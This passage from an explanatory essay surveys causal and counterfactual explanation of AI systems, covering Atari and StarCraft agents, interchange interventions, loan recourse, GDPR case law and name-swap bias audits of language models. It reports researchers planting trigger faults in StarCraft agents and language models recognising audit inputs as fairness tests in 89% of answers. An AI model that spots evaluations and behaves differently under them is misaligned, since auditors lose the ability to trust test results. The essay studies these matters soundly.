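Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote Atari games so that researchers can change the rules, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games scored lower under most modifications, including simplifications and changes only to the figures' appearance. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the best way to play, which makes a lower score ambiguous.

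A human-level causal model may still fit a system whose score falls. The Pong agent's apparent rule, locating the ball from its opponent's paddle, is a causal model in human terms, but not the one people would have guessed. To distinguish a surprising rule from no rule, researchers have to look at what the agent does after each change as well as its score.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels can still fail to respond to those objects sensibly. Blüml and colleagues found that such agents cope well with changes of colour but usually still fail when the gameplay changes. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost about 20% of their performance overall.

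How the list describes the objects matters a great deal. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same kind of network on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received each object's position relative to the player. On HackAtari's variations of the games, the first lost 30% of its score and the second lost only 4%.

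The causal abstraction condition helps explain why. With relative positions, moving the player and every object by the same amount leaves the input unchanged, so the agent must act as before. "There is a cauldron to the player's right" can then have the same effect anywhere on the screen, provided everything else in the scene has moved with it. With screen positions, the network has to learn this separately for each place. By using relative positions, the designers have built part of the abstraction into the input. This part covers only such shifts, as Derstroff and colleagues note, and doesn't guarantee that the agent treats cauldrons or enemies as a person would.

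### Marines, roaches and planted faults

Druce and colleagues then tested whether explanations from a causal model help people, using StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies. On their custom map, two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three alien "roaches" with different amounts of health. A participant could control both groups or hand one to an AI agent. Each surviving marine was worth 20 points, and the base's supply depot added up to 100 more. Participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had no background in AI.

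The researchers planted faults that made the agents fail in about a third of the waves. One agent stopped attacking and walked towards the enemies whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who knew this could take control at the right moments, or lure the enemies out of that quarter.

Participants first played alone, then with an agent, and then with an agent after receiving explanations. The explanation program showed a replay and a timeline of the agent's actions, and listed the facts that had led to each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. An experimenter guided participants through the program and had them read explanations aloud and say what the explanations meant.

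After the explanations, participants better understood when the agent would fail, and their teams scored more points. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in understanding or score without explanations. They often saw participants lure enemies away from the place that triggered the fault. If everyone played the three stages in the same order, practice may account for some of the gain in points, but it is less likely to explain such specific manoeuvres.

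The researchers tested the explanations under favourable conditions. They had written each fault as a rule about positions, health and numbers of units, so they knew a short model in those terms would fit. The Amidar agent's behaviour was not written as rules of this kind, so there was no such guarantee that a short model would fit it.

Some participants understood correct explanations but still rejected them, saying that they "made no sense" because no human would fail in that way. Others dismissed the agent as terrible after a few failures, although it was useful in most waves. Several explained it as they would a person, saying that it got overwhelmed or was scared of the big enemies. One described a tactic of going for the biggest enemy, but Druce and colleagues report that participants often gave such elaborate accounts of simple behaviour, like attacking the nearest enemy. Clear examples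 of the agent succeeding and failing, with consistent explanations of both, helped to correct these beliefs. The agent stopped fighting because it had an odd number of marines, and a method that preferred explanations people find natural would have hidden this strange reason.

### Swapping internal states

The tests so far compare a causal model with an agent's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues developed a test for whether the model's variables can be found inside a neural network. For example, a network might be trained to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A simple algorithm checks whether the first two items are equal, then whether the last two are, and then whether those two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues' method tests whether the network does the same.

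The test uses two inputs, a base and a source:

| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first answer from the source | No | No | Yes |

The experimenter runs the network on both inputs, takes the internal values that are supposed to hold the first answer in the source run, copies them into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should change from no to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is one of the approximate versions of causal abstraction and covers only internal values that some real input produces.

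A network may spread one answer over many units, so the experimenter first has to find it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the internal states for the base and the source. An alignment map $\phi$ rewrites each state as a new list of numbers, the experimenter swaps some of them, and the inverse map turns the result back into an internal state:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_b), \phi(h_s))\big)$$

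Geiger and colleagues let $\phi$ be a rotation, and train it to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

Intervening inside the network is appealing for counterfactual explanations because it doesn't require a new input. If an agent's network has a variable for whether an enemy is near, an experimenter can record its value while the agent processes one screen and insert that value while the agent processes another. This avoids smudging the screen or having an image generator add unintended changes such as wrinkles.

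### Any network, any algorithm

The test depends on the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly, which makes the test uninformative. Their proof mainly assumes that the network's internal states preserve all information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer.

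Roughly, if an internal state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough map can identify the input from the state. It can then arrange its new list of numbers so that each swap, once translated back, produces a state that gives the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to produce that output, because the map has already carried out the algorithm.

Experiments show that a human-level causal model can appear to fit a system that doesn't implement it. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested first checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible, non-linear map, swaps matched this algorithm perfectly even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. On the task with four items, swaps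 using the most complex map matched the algorithm over 80% of the time in random networks.

With rotations, the match in the language model rose during training, roughly as the model learned the task. This may be a reason to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 paper, offers some support by reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a non-linear form. But researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more informative, but admit they can't justify it formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

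Another reply is to test the map on inputs that weren't in its training data. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and such a map may be an extreme case of memorising. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on new names, its accuracy was low, so this check would have exposed the match as spurious. It isn't a complete answer, because in their other experiments the maps did work on inputs outside the training data.

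Linear maps are not entirely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and has no connections to anything later, so it can't affect the output. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the neuron is at −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and that another value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, with "are" following whenever it is above zero:

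| State | Gender neuron | Number value | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| The man's state after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap here replaces the sum of the man's two values, −3, with the sum of the woman's, 1. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the sum into a single coordinate (up to a constant factor), so raising the sum by 4 adds 2 to each value. The verb changes to "are", as it would if the model's verbs depended on gender.

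In this example, an ordinary run exposes the mistake because the model writes "is" after "the woman". A false account of the intermediate steps is harder to catch when the algorithm gives the right final answers. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found such spurious features using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

In an earlier dispute about a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues objected in 2024 that swaps can work through parts of a network's state that are normally idle, and Wu and colleagues replied that this needn't be a fault. The parasite case is harder to dismiss, because the number value is in regular use and only its link to gender is false. In the constructed model, deleting the extra neuron would stop the swap from working but leave every ordinary output unchanged. In a real model, the record of gender may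 also help to choose between "he" and "she", in which case deleting it would change other outputs and make the test less conclusive.

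## Changes that bring other changes with them: loan decisions

Lending software that takes income and savings as inputs avoids most of the difficulties that photographs and games present. Income is a field on the form, so someone explaining a refusal can change it directly, without an image generator. But people who earn more usually save more too, so the person explaining the refusal has to decide whether to change the applicant's savings as well. The fourth assumption is that this decision fits the applicant's question.

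The applicant may want to know whether changing only the income field would change the decision, which rerunning the software can settle. Or she may want to know whether a change in her life, such as a new job, would do so. That also depends on how she earns, saves and spends, and the software contains no information about that.

### A changed field and a pay rise

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, has a loan example in which the two questions get different answers. He adapted it from one by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. With all amounts in dollars, the lender grants a loan if

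income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and an applicant's savings depend on her income and her initial deposit:

savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 10,000 has savings of 15,000 + 10,000 = 25,000. Her score is 50,000 + 125,000 = 175,000, so she is 50,000 points short.

If only the income field changes, each extra dollar adds one point, and she needs an income of more than 100,000. If her savings rise with her income, each extra dollar of income also brings 30 cents of savings, which add another 1.5 points. She then needs just over 50,000/2.5 = 20,000 more, or an income of just over 70,000.

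| What changes | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 25,000 | 175,000 | Refused |
| Income field only | 72,000 | 25,000 | 197,000 | Refused |
| Income field only | 101,000 | 25,000 | 226,000 | Approved |
| Income, with savings following | 72,000 | 31,600 | 230,000 | Approved |

"She would have got the loan with an income of 72,000" is therefore false about the field and true about the pay rise. (Beckers and Karimi and colleagues use an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, and say that she would need 85,000 if her savings followed. That puts her exactly on the threshold, so she would need slightly more.)

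The two answers can also lead to different advice. She could get the loan by raising her savings alone to just over 35,000, an increase of 40%. This looks much easier than doubling her income, but her income also has to rise by only 40% once we count the savings that a pay rise brings.

To reach the third row of the table in real life, she would have to find a better job and also get rid of 15,300 in savings, because an income of 101,000 would bring her savings to 40,300 rather than 25,000. Karimi and colleagues point out that keeping a variable unchanged can take effort, which the usual measures of distance don't count. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. This means working out what else each possible action would change, then checking what the software would decide.

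Sometimes the consequences make an action less effective. In another of their examples, a team wants a higher rice yield and can choose where to put the paddy. A counterfactual explanation suggests higher ground, but moving up 100 metres lowers the temperature by about one degree. If the program adds 2 points for the extra height and takes off 2 for the cooling, the move leaves the score unchanged.

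Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the fields named in an explanation produces the predicted input only if those fields affect no others. The result covers whether a person reaches that exact input, not whether the decision changes. Our applicant would still get the loan with an income of 101,000 and more savings than needed.

To give her the lower figure, somebody has to know how she saves. Suppose she has the same income and savings today but puts aside 20% of her income instead of 30%. Her initial deposit must then have been 15,000, and she needs an income of more than 75,000. If she puts aside 10%, she needs more than about 83,300. The software is the same in every case, so nobody could find the right figure by testing it.

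Karimi and colleagues describe the rule as people saving 30% of their salary, which takes time. If our applicant reapplies a week after her pay rise, her savings will have hardly changed, so the figure for the income field alone will be closer to what she needs.

### The safety-deposit box

Beckers adds that people with savings of more than 1,000,000 rent a safety-deposit box at the bank. Everyone with a box gets a loan, since savings of that size are worth over 5,000,000 points. A program trained on past applications could therefore learn to predict approval from the box alone. Yet, as Beckers says, it would be absurd to advise someone to rent a box to get a loan.

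It's absurd because in his example the program only predicts decisions that the lender makes by the formula. If the bank let the program make the decisions, and the program relied on the box, taking one out would get our applicant the loan. The bank's software differed in the same way from the program that estimates the risk of diabetes.

No past applicant had both a box and small savings, so past applications can't show whether the program relies on the box or on the savings. An engineer can test this by entering that combination and seeing what the program returns. An unrealistic input can therefore be better evidence of what the program uses than a realistic one.

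### Listing what people must leave alone

An applicant can act on a correct explanation and still be refused. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that an income of 72,000 would have been enough. She finds a job with that salary, concludes that her savings no longer matter and spends 10,000 of them. With savings of 21,600, she scores only 180,000 and is refused again.

Beckers wants explanations to prevent this misunderstanding by naming the variables that people must not interfere with. He begins with explanations of what would guarantee an outcome, and distinguishes three senses in which some values can be sufficient for it:

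- They are weakly sufficient if they guarantee the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- They are directly sufficient if they guarantee the outcome whatever anyone does to the other variables.
- They are strongly sufficient along a list of variables if they guarantee the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on the variables in the list, whatever happens to the rest. The values must also fix everything on the list.

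Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan, because they are worth 225,005 points by themselves. An income of 50,000 with an initial deposit of 25,000 is weakly sufficient. Together they lead to savings of 40,000 and a score of 250,000, but an applicant who then spends 20,000 of her savings scores 150,000 and does not get the loan. The same income and deposit are strongly sufficient along a list that contains her savings.

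Beckers defines a sufficient explanation as a set of values together with such a list, and a good one has no unnecessary values or list entries. Leaving a variable alone is different from holding it fixed. Somebody has to intervene to hold our applicant's savings at 25,000 while her income rises. If everyone leaves her savings alone, they grow to 31,600 by the usual rule.

A counterfactual explanation needs one more part, because some variables may have to keep their actual values. Beckers takes this from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, in which such variables are called a witness. The explanation is correct if the actual income guarantees the refusal and the alternative income guarantees an approval, with the same witness and the same list of variables to leave alone. Both figures for our applicant pass once the missing parts are filled in:

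| Income that would have changed the decision | Held at its actual value | Left to follow as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 101,000 instead of 50,000 | Savings of 25,000 | – |
| 72,000 instead of 50,000 | Initial deposit of 10,000 | Savings |

In ordinary words, the second row means that she would have got the loan on an income of 72,000 if she had started with the same deposit and kept saving as she does now. This explanation is only slightly longer than the usual one, and she can see from it that she shouldn't spend the extra money.

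Some facts matter even though changing them would not have changed the decision. Beckers describes an applicant with an income of 250,000, an initial deposit of 50,000 and savings of 125,000. She would have got the loan on any income, since the deposit alone is worth 250,000 points. But her income is also enough by itself, which an income of 200,000 would not be. Beckers therefore counts her having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 as an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to know if she is considering taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending her savings.

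His definitions assume complete knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which he admits is hard to get. A bank that knows only roughly how its customers save couldn't give our applicant an exact figure, but it could still tell her whether its estimate assumes her savings stay the same.

### Why assuming independence hides the problem

Many methods for advising people how to change a decision treat the input variables as causally independent, meaning that none affects another. In the loan example, this is equivalent to replacing the rule for savings with "savings = 25,000". A pay rise then has the same effect as a change to the income field, so the answer to both questions is "more than 100,000".

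Beckers proves in general that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent when no input affects another. In that case, it also makes no difference whether a counterfactual holds all, some or none of the other inputs fixed, and several definitions of an actual cause become equivalent.

In the counterfactual case, this is because two of these notions can disagree only about variables that the change affects, and under independence the decision is the only such variable. A researcher who assumes independence therefore can't tell from her results if she has answered the wrong question.

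The assumption is about causes, so a correlation between two fields doesn't by itself refute it. Something outside the form might affect both. But the assumption fails if income affects savings, as it usually does, even if the software accurately predicts who will repay.

### Keeping the causal laws and changing what came before

In Beckers's definitions, as in Pearl's procedure, a counterfactual change is an intervention, which overrides a rule and leaves everything earlier unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) defines an alternative that keeps all the rules and changes the earlier conditions.

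One of their illustrations is Pearl's firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If we intervene only on the first rifleman so that he doesn't shoot, the captain still signals, the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, we keep the rule that the first rifleman shoots whenever the captain signals. His not shooting then means that the captain didn't signal and the court didn't give the order, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives.

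Suppose our applicant's savings had been 32,500. If somebody had paid 7,500 into her account, her income would still be 50,000 and her score would be 212,500, so the lender would refuse her. Under backtracking, the higher savings must follow from her income and initial deposit by the usual rule. If her income were still 50,000 and her deposit had been 17,500, she would again score 212,500 and be refused. With the original deposit and an income of 75,000, she would score 237,500 and get the loan.

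A backtracking question can thus have several answers, and choosing between them requires some measure of how close each alternative is to what happened. One option that von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest is to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{change in income})^2}{\sigma_{\text{income}}^2} + \frac{(\text{change in deposit})^2}{\sigma_{\text{deposit}}^2}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means that the condition could more easily have been different. To explain an AI decision, they would start from a different output and ask which inputs would most likely have led to it. If our applicant's income and deposit could have varied equally easily, the nearest way for her to reach the threshold is an income of 54,000 and a deposit of 18,000. If $\sigma$ is ten times smaller for the deposit, the answer is about 69,200 and 10,400. As with the distances in Wachter and colleagues' search, someone has to choose the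 measure.

Backtracking never returns an answer that changes only the income field. Under the rule, an income of 100,000 leads to savings of at least 30,000, so an applicant with savings of 25,000 would need an initial deposit of −5,000, which is impossible. Because every answer obeys the rules, von Kügelgen and colleagues expect backtracking explanations to stay closer to a program's training data.

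But a true backtracking counterfactual can be bad advice. "If she had had a safety-deposit box, she would have got the loan" is true, because under the rules she would have had a box only if her savings had been over 1,000,000. Backtracking counterfactuals also can't show which way causation runs. If two variables always have the same value, the same counterfactuals are true whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

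Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this limit and recommend using interventions to give advice. They propose backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, partly because it requires less causal knowledge. This seems right for diagnosis, but an applicant who contests a decision because a clerk mistyped her income should ask how changing the income field alone would affect the decision.

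Later work makes both kinds of counterfactual easier to use. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) uses deep generative models to compute the backtracking kind, and its method includes standard counterfactual explanations as a special case. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) covers causation with and without backtracking in one framework that specifies whether the background conditions may change.

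People switch between the two ways of reasoning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants backtracked more often when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, while most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. An applicant who hears "if your savings had been higher" may therefore imagine either a gift from a relative or a better-paid career, and only the career would change her income.

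### Office plants and salaries

Even when an explanation is correct about a program, people may take it as a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with salaries. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wants to earn more. There were three groups:

- The control group heard nothing about AI.
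- The prediction group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000, and which factors it used.
- The explanation group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Some of the nine factors, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as an office plant or a smart watch, seem irrelevant, and a few, such as renting a penthouse, look more like results of a high salary. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

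The explanation group gave higher recommendations than the control and prediction groups (p < 0.001 for both), which didn't differ reliably from each other (p = 0.74). The explanations didn't detectably change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, beyond the effect of learning about the system's prediction (p = 0.36). Recommendations increased for most factors, but the increase wasn't significant for education and employment sector, where ratings were already high.

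In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn repeated all three conditions with and without a warning. The warning to the explanation group was that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations concern those correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. Without the warning, the explanation group again gave the highest recommendations. With it, their recommendations were lower (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from the prediction group's.

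This is reasonable evidence that counterfactual explanations can change what people recommend, and that a short warning can reduce the effect. Tešić and Hahn calculated that the effect in the first experiment was fairly small. They invented the factors and explanations, and every explanation implied that the factor went with a higher salary. Participants saw the warning again just before they answered, so the experiment can't show whether they would remember it a month later when deciding what to do.

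The mistake in the experiment also differs from our applicant's. Tom's employer sets his salary and the AI system only predicts it, so changing the prediction doesn't change his salary. The lender's software makes the loan decision, and a higher income does help. A warning that the software has learned only correlations would be wrong for this lender. Our applicant needs to know whether the figure she received was calculated with her savings unchanged.

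### What the EU's highest court asked for

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much this right requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

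The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that, for this kind of profiling, the Austrian court "could" accept an explanation of how different values for "the personal data taken into account" would have changed the outcome.

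That is a counterfactual explanation, and the wording points to the question about the software's inputs, since it concerns the data the system took into account and the procedure the company applied to them. The Court also says the right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and that they need to understand the reasons for the decision to do so. The Court doesn't discuss what would happen if someone changed her circumstances, or whether other data would change as a result.

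The Court therefore doesn't require companies to have a causal model of their customers' lives. It offers counterfactual explanations as one possibility and leaves the decision to the national court. On this reading, our lender could tell the applicant that, with the same savings, she would have needed an income of more than $100,000. This is accurate and could help her contest the refusal, but if she used it as a salary target for her next job, she would aim $30,000 too high.

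## Race and sex: attributes that no single input carries

A refused applicant may want to know whether the lender would have approved her had she been White, or a man. Researchers often answer this kind of question by changing one input, such as a field for race or sex, or the applicant's name. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision discriminates by race if race alone made a difference to it.
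2. The name or field stands for the person's race.
3. So if swapping the name or field changes the decision, the decision discriminates by race.

The first premise has some support in American law. Phenomenal World (2019) reports that Judea Pearl bases his account of discrimination on the decision in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had been the same".

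The second premise comes from experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### Name swaps and hiring decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models saw one candidate at a time, with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

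GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" more often for White names, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. These results support a claim about how each model treats two groups of names with this prompt, and they show that a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

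They are less informative about any one applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average preference for Black names, but its figures imply that it accepted only the White-named candidate in about 1,460 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180. An applicant whom this model rejected under a Black name might therefore have got the interview under a White name.

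Even then, race may not be the reason. A model sensitive to small changes might also switch its answer when one White name replaces another. Gao and colleagues always paired a Black name with a White one, so we can't tell from their data how often this happens. The average gap is better evidence about race than any single pair, because the arbitrary effects of particular names should partly cancel out.

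### How context and format change the results

The rest of the prompt can matter a lot. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the four models in their main comparison showed almost no difference by race. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, all four favoured Black candidates, one by 11%.

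Across all their tests, which included telling models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12%. These differences consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This is good evidence that a model can pass an audit with a simple prompt and still respond to names when an employer uses a longer one.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 applications in each area and 40 names, and asked the models to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed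 by only 0.2 percentage points, and the interval around that difference included zero.

To test whether their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method reliably detected disparities of at least 0.25 positions, but not smaller ones. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about as much as or more than any demographic effect they measured.

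In some rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one application under names associated with four racial groups. The models always ranked these applicants equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show anything specific to race. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers.

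Employers rarely receive four identical applications, so holding everything else the same, as the first premise requires, had produced an unusual input that the models could recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applicants with different qualifications, balanced so that each race appeared equally often with each level of qualification.

Their results support the claim that these five models did not respond strongly to these names in short prompts. They don't contradict the results of Karvonen and Marks, who used older models and longer prompts. Smaller effects, and effects in other settings, remain possible. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found no overall difference in scores when researchers added Indian names to résumés, but warns that particular combinations of model and job may still show one.

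### What else a name signals

The second premise is that a name stands for race. But names also suggest social class, age and where a family comes from. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from the class associations of names, and that people rate some names as more foreign than others.

Suppose a screening program gives 70 points to an applicant whose name is common in richer families and 66 to one whose name is common in poorer families, regardless of race. Researchers choose names for an audit, and three-quarters of their White names but only a quarter of their Black names are common in richer families. The White names average 69 points and the Black names 67. The 2-point gap disappears if they compare White and Black names of the same class.

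The opposite error is also possible, because a model that doesn't associate the chosen names with race may treat them alike and still discriminate when it has a clearer signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran say this may explain their small effects, but they didn't measure what the models inferred from the names.

A field that states the applicant's race avoids both problems, but a model can respond to it differently than to a name or a way of speaking. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which language models responded more favorably to an explicit statement of race than to the same information conveyed indirectly. So the result of changing the field may not hold for an applicant whose race the model infers from her dialect.

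Removing the name doesn't remove the attribute either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studied nine models using invented résumés from five ethnocultural groups in Australia. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), it found that a résumé's prose can reveal a person's background after identifying details are gone. *Beyond the Name* warns that recovering someone's background doesn't prove that it affects hiring decisions. But it creates a problem for name swaps, because the new name may suggest one background while the prose still suggests another.

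Karvonen and Marks tested a signal other than the name. They added one line to anonymous résumés, which made the candidate a member of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The models' decisions differed with the college. Although the researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, they accept that a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. (Morehouse is also a men's college, and Emory isn't.)

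Their best evidence that race was involved came from inside the models. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged a model's internal states for White people and for Black people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then ran the model on the résumés and moved each internal state to the midpoint along that direction. This significantly reduced the difference between colleges. So the models' response to the colleges seems to have depended on something that also distinguished Black people from White people in the scenarios. This could include class, if the names in the scenarios also signalled class.

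### Whether race or sex can change alone

Researchers could choose names matched for class, but this assumes that race and class can be separated. The most serious objection to the first premise is that they cannot be fully separated.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the school accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments; women had more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. In Pearl's analysis, the direct effect of sex is what would change if applicants applied to the same departments but reported a different sex. He treats this effect as intentional discrimination, separate from the effect of sex through choice of department.

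Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this separation misunderstands sex as a social category. They argue that part of what it means to be a woman in a society is that people expect her to prefer some subjects to others. In their view, such patterns aren't simply effects of the category but partly constitute it, as a row of black pixels constitutes a bar.

Their analogy is with being Catholic, which consists partly of going to Mass and accepting the Pope's authority. If a causal model had a separate variable for "Catholic", someone could replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means. Causal models need this independence, called modularity, so that an intervention on one part leaves the others intact. If the category consists partly of the other variables, nobody can change it while holding them all fixed.

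Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that the social patterns explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere. If they affected which careers people were encouraged to pursue, rejecting someone for her earlobes would be a different kind of act. A test for the effect of sex that removes all the social patterns would therefore leave out what made the question important.

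*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) applies the argument to experiments with matched candidates, whose credentials are the same on paper but don't mean the same thing to an employer. A researcher can put the same high-school diploma on two résumés, but American schools are segregated and unequal, so an employer may think less of the diploma when the applicant is Black. If the résumés name a well-known, mostly White school, the employer might make other assumptions.

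This is a strong argument against saying that a name swap measures the effect of race alone, but a weaker one against doing the swap. If an employer values a diploma less because of the name above it, an audit should detect that, and swapping the name can do so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, and that an experimenter could present a decision-maker with a Catholic who rejects the Pope's infallibility. An experimenter can similarly change the name on one résumé without society having to change.

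Kohler-Hausmann herself considers these experiments valuable. She thinks they provide evidence of discrimination because most people agree that candidates with those credentials ought to be treated alike. She imagines a man and a woman who have identical résumés and wear identical skirts to apply for jobs. If employers offer the man fewer jobs, the experiment alone can't show whether this is sex discrimination, because that depends on what one thinks employers may fairly expect people to wear.

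Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a counterfactual about race presupposes. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To assess this claim, we have to say what makes someone Latina and which alternative versions of Nora are similar enough to the real one. An alternative Nora might have the same job and income, or she might have had a different life from birth.

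They criticise a definition of fairness by Kusner and colleagues (2017), under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, with actual value $a$ and alternative $a'$, $X$ the person's other recorded features, $U$ the background conditions and $\hat{Y}$ the decision. The definition requires that, for every possible decision $y$,

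$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

Kasirzadeh and Smart read this as keeping everything else about the person the same. But the formula holds only the background conditions fixed, so features that the attribute affects can change with it. Suppose a lender looks only at income, and past discrimination lowered Nora's pay below the threshold. Changing a field for ethnicity has no effect, but in a causal model where a different ethnicity would have raised her pay above the threshold, she gets the loan. As with the applicant's savings, both answers can be correct, but the second requires a causal model of how ethnicity affected her pay.

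Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that changing race by itself may only make sense on a biological view of race, which they reject. This seems too strong, because an engineer can replace "Latina" with another word on a form and observe the result without holding a biological view of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer a similar suggestion about perceived race by pointing out that people disagree about what race is. That disagreement is a good reason for researchers to state exactly which cue they changed, but it doesn't make the test meaningless.

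### Perceptions, signals and bundles

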